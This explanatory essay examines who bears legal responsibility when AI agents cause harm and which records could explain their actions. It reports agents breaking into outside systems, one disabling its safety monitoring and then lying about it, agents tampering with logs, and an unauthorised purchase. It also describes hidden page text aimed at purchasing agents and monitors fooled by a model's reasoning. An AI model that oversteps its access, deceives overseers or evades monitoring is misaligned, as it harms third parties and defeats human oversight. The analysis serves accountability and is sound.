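An employee who must approve 200 chatbot replies an hour has 18 seconds for each, too little to look up an airline's refund policy and compare it with the reply. If the employee misses an error, the company can blame them for approving the reply, even though the company set the pace and chose the chatbot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

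When a signer cannot check a chatbot's statements, has no time to, or cannot safely refuse to sign, the signature shifts blame to the signer without making the statements more accurate. An employee may also be unable to pay for the harm. If Air Canada had paid someone to approve replies as fast as its chatbot wrote them, Moffatt would still have needed a refund from the airline. It would be fairer to hold signers responsible for the checks they could have made and the company responsible for everything else.

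## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts?

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, but he bought the ticket himself. An AI agent can also make the purchase. Some companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). If an agent does something nobody asked for or expected, it is hard to say whose act it was.

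### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody can justly take the blame for some of the things learning machines do. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over responsibility. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
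3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control a particular act.
4. Often no human can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than the supervisor, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs him money. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

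The third step needs some adjustment for today's agents, since most language models do not keep changing their weights while they work. An agent's acts are still hard to predict, because developers never wrote the rules its model follows and because its behaviour also depends on every page and message it reads during a task.

The first step is easier to dispute. Suppose a company's agent places 50,000 orders a year, and one in 10,000 is badly wrong. Nobody can predict which orders will go wrong, but the company can expect about five a year. If the company knows this and still lets the agent spend without limit, it seems reasonable to hold the company responsible for all five. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they are "not a guarantee against errors", but people are often held responsible for risks without any guarantee. A restaurant that serves undercooked chicken is responsible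 even though it cannot predict which customer will fall ill. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

This reply is strongest when an organisation could have measured the risk, limited it or managed without the agent. It is weaker when a supplier hid the failure rate from a small business, or when an agent fails in a way nobody had imagined. It also doesn't show that any individual deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because courts often order people to pay compensation when they did nothing morally wrong.

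### Blaming the nearest person

Organisations can also hold the wrong person responsible when responsibility is unclear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

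In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, and that it had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on a person watching a machine work for hours, and people who do that tend to stop paying attention.

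### Is an agent its user's tool?

The simplest legal approach is to treat an agent like any other tool and attribute its acts to the person using it. A US appeals court took this approach in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon did not want the assistant on its site. In March, a federal judge had barred Perplexity from using it there, reasoning that a customer's consent could not replace Amazon's, as JOLT Digest explains.

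The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The federal anti-hacking statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, did the accessing. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They noted that there was almost no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

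The comparison with a tool is imperfect because a toolmaker does not normally help with the job. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to a passage of the opinion reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, thinks a court could treat a company as the responsible party if it does enough of the work. He calls the line between toolmaker and responsible party "undefined and currently invisible".

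### Contracts that nobody saw

Agents that buy things also make contracts. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. This rule doesn't determine what should happen if the contract's terms are absurd.

A Singapore case about cryptocurrency addressed that question. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran an exchange, changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other markets. This program normally placed most of the orders that kept trading going, so the exchange gradually ran short of offers. Its software then treated two customers as unable to repay their loans and bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each when there were too few other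 orders to base a price on. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine replied that the contracts resulted from a mistake. One side's mistake does not usually undo a contract, but it can if the other side knew about it. The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), cites the case of a shop that accidentally advertised a $3,854 printer online for $66. Buyers who had ordered hundreds of them sued and lost.

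In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), no human on either side knew of the cryptocurrency trades until after they had happened. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal therefore examined the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the company's program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered what he had learned between writing the program and the trades. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep the program running in unusual conditions. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

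Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm a third party.

The majority's test relies on B2C2's program being "deterministic", by which the court meant that it always gives the same output for the same input and does just what its programmer told it to do. A language model at a temperature of zero can come close to the first property, but nobody has told it what to do with a particular offer. If an agent built on such a model had asked for 10 bitcoin, lawyers could question every engineer who worked on it without finding one who had ever thought about the price of ether. The engineers' ignorance would then protect the company using the agent,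 even if the agent regularly sought out other people's mistakes because someone had told it to maximise profit. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

The majority's approach would still work where a company discovers its agent exploiting mistakes and leaves it running, because the company then has the relevant knowledge, whoever built the model. Mance's question about a reasonable trader would also work, because it does not depend on a programmer. But that approach would make automated contracts less certain, since a party who regretted a trade could try to undo it by arguing that the price had been obviously wrong.

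### Negligence and California's new statute

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. It suits the decision to deploy an agent fairly well, because a court can ask whether the company tested the agent, limited what it could do and checked on it. The claimant generally has to show that the company should have foreseen this kind of harm, not the exact way it happened.

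Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

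AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new ground for suing. A claimant must still prove a breach of an existing duty, such as the general duty of ordinary care described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to someone else's fault. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the company that deployed it can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, which could reopen Matthias's responsibility gap.

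That argument should become harder to make as agents cause more publicised incidents. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents carried out by agents as foreseeable. But reasonable care may not eliminate the risk, and the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate when it doesn't. A company that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law, so the victim bears the loss.

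### Liability without fault

An employer must generally pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Courts could apply the same principle to AI agents. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that, in seeking the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. If human buyers did this, their employers could be liable for price-fixing that no director had ordered. A company should not be able to avoid that liability by replacing its buyers with software.

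An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court would therefore have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been at fault. That is easy enough to answer for price-fixing, but much harder for a job no person could do, such as repricing thousands of goods every second.

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

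Suppose a father asks a shopping agent for nut-free snacks, and it orders biscuits containing peanuts, which put his daughter in hospital. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that the girl was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Several rules in the directive would help them:

- If their claim is plausible, the court can order the agent's maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to, the court presumes a defect.
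- If the family establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that it did.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.
- If the fault lay in a model that the maker had built into the agent, both the maker and the model's developer can be liable.

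The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though EU countries may remove that defence in some circumstances. The defence is narrower than Matthias's argument about unpredictable acts. If researchers already knew that such agents sometimes misread ingredient lists, the maker could not use the defence just because it did not foresee this particular mistake.

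The directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury and for certain damage to property and data, so a business that loses money on a bad order cannot claim under it. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims and was not limited to individuals. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

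Under the fullest form of strict liability, whoever deployed an agent would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if no one was careless and the agent was not defective. Keepers of dangerous animals often face this rule. It would give a company a reason to consider whether it needs an agent at all, which courts seldom consider in negligence cases. The rule would be reasonable for agents that control heavy machinery, but excessive for those that schedule meetings.

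### A ruinous order

Suppose Larkfield, a chain of ten cafés, sets up a purchasing agent that runs on another firm's model. Larkfield's buyer, Ines, tells the agent to keep the cafés stocked with coffee at the best price. The agent reads a false claim on a web page that frost has destroyed most of Brazil's coffee crop and that prices will triple. It orders £900,000 worth of beans, a six-year supply, at the normal price from a wholesaler that has never dealt with Larkfield. Most of the beans will go stale before the cafés can use them.

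The wholesaler wants Larkfield to pay, and Larkfield wants to recover its loss from somebody else. The details vary by country, but in England or the United States the claims would look roughly like this:

| Defendant | What the claimant must prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, the user | Larkfield must prove that she disobeyed instructions or was careless | Larkfield has her instructions, her prompt and any record of her approval |
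| Larkfield, the deployer | The wholesaler must prove that Larkfield let the agent place orders and that it placed this one | The wholesaler has the order, and Larkfield has the agent's permissions |
| The model's developer | Larkfield must prove a broken promise in their contract, or carelessness and a duty to protect Larkfield from financial loss | The developer has its test results, and Larkfield may have a log of what the agent did |
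| The page's owner | Larkfield must prove that the owner lied to make readers act on the claim, or carelessly broke a duty owed to Larkfield | The owner has its drafts and messages, and may have changed the page since |

Ines is the easiest person to blame. If the agent asked her to approve the order and she clicked "yes" without reading it, she was careless. But if Larkfield sent her 200 such requests a day, she is in the moral crumple zone. Either way, suing her would recover little of the money.

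Larkfield will probably have to pay the wholesaler. In *Quoine*, the majority distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistaken assumption about the circumstances. Larkfield's agent got the price and quantity it ordered and was wrong only about Brazil. Mance's test would not help Larkfield much either, because a wholesaler that knows nothing about a new customer has no obvious reason to suspect a large order at the normal price.

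*The developer* would be hard to hold liable. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and software contracts often cap what a supplier must pay. Larkfield could rerun the same version of the agent with and without the page to test whether the page caused the order. But to show carelessness, it would also need the developer's tests of how readily the model relied on false pages. The developer could answer that Larkfield never set a spending limit, and that a limit of £20,000 would have prevented the loss.

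*The page's owner* may have made an honest mistake, and publishers do not generally owe a duty of care to everyone who might read them. Larkfield would have a much better case if the page contained text invisible to people that told purchasing agents to buy immediately, because that would be strong evidence of intent. The court would still have to decide whether Larkfield relied on a page that nobody there had read. If the wholesaler itself had written the page, Larkfield could probably cancel the contract for misrepresentation.

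Larkfield is therefore likely to bear most of the loss. That seems fair, since it could have prevented the order most easily. It would be less fair if the developer had advertised the model as safe to leave unsupervised with a company's money, and Larkfield might then have a claim based on that promise.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

Some have suggested making the agent a legal person, able to own property and be sued. Companies already have this status without having minds. If Larkfield's agent had its own funds, the wholesaler could claim against those without anyone working out how much of the order was due to Ines, Larkfield or the developer. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year.

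The main objection to making the agent a legal person is that somebody would have to provide its money. If Larkfield gave it £1,000 and the law made the agent solely liable, the wholesaler would lose £899,000, and Larkfield could take large risks while putting up little money. Legislators could require a minimum fund, but that would amount to compulsory insurance with an extra legal person involved. It is also unclear what the person would be, since a thousand copies of one model might be working for different companies on the same day, and the developer might replace the model the next. A company is also a legal person, but it has directors whom a court can question or punish.

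Whether an AI system could ever deserve rights for its own sake is a separate question, because a legislature could protect a system from mistreatment without letting it take on its owner's debts.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurers can pay victims without anyone first deciding who was to blame. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. Under a 2018 British statute, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, and has more money and expertise for that dispute than an injured pedestrian does. Insurers could also encourage precautions by charging less for AI agents with spending limits and good logs.

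However, the failures of AI agents may be harder to insure than car crashes because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing £400,000. The expected cost is £4 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, between 4 and 17 companies will usually claim, for a total of no more than £6.8 million. If they would all come from a single flaw in a shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and £400 million in a bad one, which would bankrupt it if its premiums covered only the average cost.

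Insurers also have little past data for estimating the risk, and a developer's update can make that data obsolete. The EU's new directive does not make insurance compulsory, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. EU countries may set up funds to compensate victims who cannot recover damages from anyone, preferably without using public money.

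Requiring insurance for every agent would burden small businesses for little benefit. Insurance requirements make more sense for agents that can injure strangers, who had no say in whether the agent was used. Larkfield's wholesaler, by contrast, could protect itself by asking for a deposit before shipping six years' worth of coffee.

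## What records can explain an AI agent's actions?

To prove that a false web page had led to its ruinous coffee order, Larkfield would need a record of what its agent had read. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to look for such records after learning that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally on a task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another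 government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began the review because its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). After documenting the breach, OpenAI took another four weeks to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first but should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised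 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Services Australia could confirm for itself that the portal had a weakness. But a server's records show only the requests that reach it, so the agency depended on OpenAI to tell it what task the agent had been working on and what else the agent had tried.

Late discovery was not unusual. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

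### Anthropic's search

In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

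Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record a model's written reasoning and its actions. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the outside investigation was useful before it had produced any findings.

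Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of whether the search misses incidents. A search that overlooked half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and the known incidents may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

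### What the record should hold

An agent's account of its actions can be false, so investigators also need records of what it changed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a program's connection to OpenAI's safety monitoring in October, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation". A comparison of the code before and after would have shown that the connection was gone.

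The main record should come from software that the agent cannot alter, such as the program that carries out its commands. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and giving investigators access to the system itself. They point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Official advice is less detailed. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) suggested that organisations log their agents' "actions and outcomes". It did not yet know about the Medicare breach, which had happened five weeks earlier.

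In February 2025, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, and it bought $31.43 worth of groceries without his consent, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI had said Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything. A fuller record could help explain why the agent made the purchase anyway.

| Part of the record | What it would contain for this purchase | What it could settle |
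|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words | Whether he asked for a comparison or a purchase |
| Permissions | The shopping account and card the agent could use, and the rule about confirmation | Whether the agent could buy, and whether it was allowed to |
| Version | The model, its settings and the developer's standing instructions that day | Which system an expert should test later |
| Inputs read | The shop's pages as the agent received them | Whether a page told agents to buy |
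| Tools called | Each click and entry, with the time | Whether the agent or the user placed the order |
| Results | The shop's confirmation and the card charge | What the agent bought, and for how much |
| Approvals | Any request for confirmation and the user's answer | Whether the safeguard worked |
| Seal | A code that links each entry to the one before | Whether anyone changed the record afterwards |

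This record would show that the user had authorised only a comparison and that the agent had bought the groceries without asking him. The record might not explain why the agent didn't ask, especially if OpenAI had only trained the model to ask for confirmation and had not enforced that step in ordinary code.

The seal can use hashes, the short codes that Indian courts require for electronic records. The software calculates the seal for each entry from the entry itself and the previous seal:

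sₙ = H(eₙ, sₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the entry, sₙ is its seal, and H is the function that calculates the hash. If somebody edits entry 5, its seal changes, and so does every later one. The company could still recalculate all of them, so it should regularly send the latest seal to someone outside, such as the customer. Even then, a seal, like the hash of a Horizon printout, can't show that an entry was true or that the software recorded everything.

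### Finding out why

Anthropic first reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company's evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet simulated in its written reasoning. In September the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written. Experiments had already shown that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

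Anthropic learned more by restarting the models partway through the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5's actions until it was unambiguous, so a hint that the internet was real would probably not have stopped the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A warning about authorisation might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident.

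These experiments needed more than a bare list of actions. They also showed that one good outcome had been lucky. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. A log records only one of the many things an agent might have done, so good behaviour in a single run is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's training and could not find a single root cause for the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues describe an earlier case, an April 2025 OpenAI update that made a chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. If a developer with complete records can't always say why its model did something, a court should not expect an outside expert to. But a court can often decide whether a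 company was careless without knowing why the model acted as it did. Anthropic, for example, thinks the incidents would not have happened if it had properly isolated the tests from the internet.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and requires developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The July 2026 amendment also delayed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. Many agents, probably including Larkfield's coffee buyer, are not high-risk systems.

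The six-month minimum is also short. Anthropic found the January incident in August, and by then a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them.

Some duties to report incidents have already begun:

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days after learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, although the delay to the high-risk rules makes its present scope uncertain |
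| EU AI Act, general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

The Medicare breach probably did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European rules would be hard to apply to an internal agent that entered an Australian website.

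If a 15-day limit had applied, it would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach, and OpenAI would have had to report by about 27 August, two weeks before it did. The limit would not have shortened the eight weeks before that discovery. A company that seldom searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report, so a reporting rule also needs to require companies to search their logs.

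The European rules protect some of the evidence. The developer of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

Australia plans to go further. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the plan in November, and the government expects to legislate in 2027. The proposed regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The details could still change. The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only to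 "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and the government has not released the review behind it.

### Identifying the agent

Services Australia might have learned of the breach sooner if the agent's requests had shown whose agent it was. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of a system an identifier linked to information such as whom to contact if something goes wrong. Similarly, an aircraft's registration mark identifies the individual aircraft, not just its model.

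An identifier would also let investigators compare records. If a shop's log and a developer's log contain the same identifier, the shop can check whether the developer's account of the agent's visit is complete. Neither company could edit its record of the visit without creating a mismatch.

A digital signature can stop somebody from forging OpenAI's identifier, but an agent can still leave its identifier out and browse like a person. A permanent identifier would also let websites track the agent's user across sites. A developer could prevent this by issuing a new identifier for each task, but then only the developer could connect the tasks, so it would control the evidence.

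### Lessons from air accidents

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, both in casings designed to survive a crash. Regulators, not airlines, decide what the devices must record. After a serious accident, a public body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the recorders. It can ask the manufacturer's engineers to help, but it writes its own conclusions.

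The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less freedom. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

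Anthropic offered broader terms for its own incidents. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and extending it required both sides to agree. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a further expansion in October. These terms are generous but voluntary, so another company could refuse to offer them, whereas an airline cannot refuse an NTSB investigation of a crash.

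Aviation is an imperfect model, because a plane crash is obvious and the Medicare breach was not. Agents may also cause far more small incidents than any public body could investigate, so a legislature would have to reserve full inquiries for the serious ones. Recorders also do not always preserve the evidence. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so it recorded over the accident before anybody switched it off.

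Air accident inquiries aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, partly so that people will speak openly. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. If AI inquiries followed the same rule, victims would still need court-ordered disclosure to get evidence for their claims.

### Privacy, cost and volume

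A complete log of an agent that manages someone's email would contain the email, including messages from people who never agreed to share anything with an AI company. Some businesses therefore want their supplier to keep nothing. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a product that combines "zero data retention" with automatic monitoring for misuse. This monitoring can flag misuse, but someone still needs to keep the evidence for an investigator, and the business could do that itself. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers who receive an alert to preserve the relevant tool calls and application records, and warns that the agent may already have completed the action.

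A company could also keep a hash of each email instead of the email itself. If the sender later produced a copy, an investigator could check whether it was exactly what the agent had read. Keeping only the hash would protect the contents fairly well, but if everyone deleted the email, nobody could recover it from the hash.

Storing text is cheap. If each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts took up a megabyte, storing them all would cost less than $10,000 a month at a monthly rate of $20 per terabyte. But a person who spent ten minutes reading each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would need more than 700 years of full-time work, so companies have to let AI do most of the reading.

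An AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the agent it is reviewing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. In the test, the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators can reduce this risk by having another program check the actions without seeing the reasoning, and by reading a random sample of the transcripts the AI reviewer passed.

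### Safety cases

Logs help after something has gone wrong. Before using a system, an organisation can vouch for it with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following an inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people.

A safety case for one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests might claim that the model cannot harm outside systems because the test environment has no internet connection and a monitor will stop the model if it finds one. Each of these two supporting claims would need its own evidence. Engineers could check the first by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. The sentence in the prompt that told Claude it had no access would not be evidence, because it only restated the claim. If someone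 had written out the argument and run this check just before each test, they would probably have found the misconfiguration.

A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. The writers also usually want the system to pass. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without checking it properly.

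Whoever checks a safety case therefore needs the time and skill to find its faults, and must be able to reject it without losing the next contract. A public body could meet the last condition more easily than a firm that the developer pays. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models, but the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find capable people. The checkers should also choose which transcripts to read, since Anthropic's first search left out an incident.
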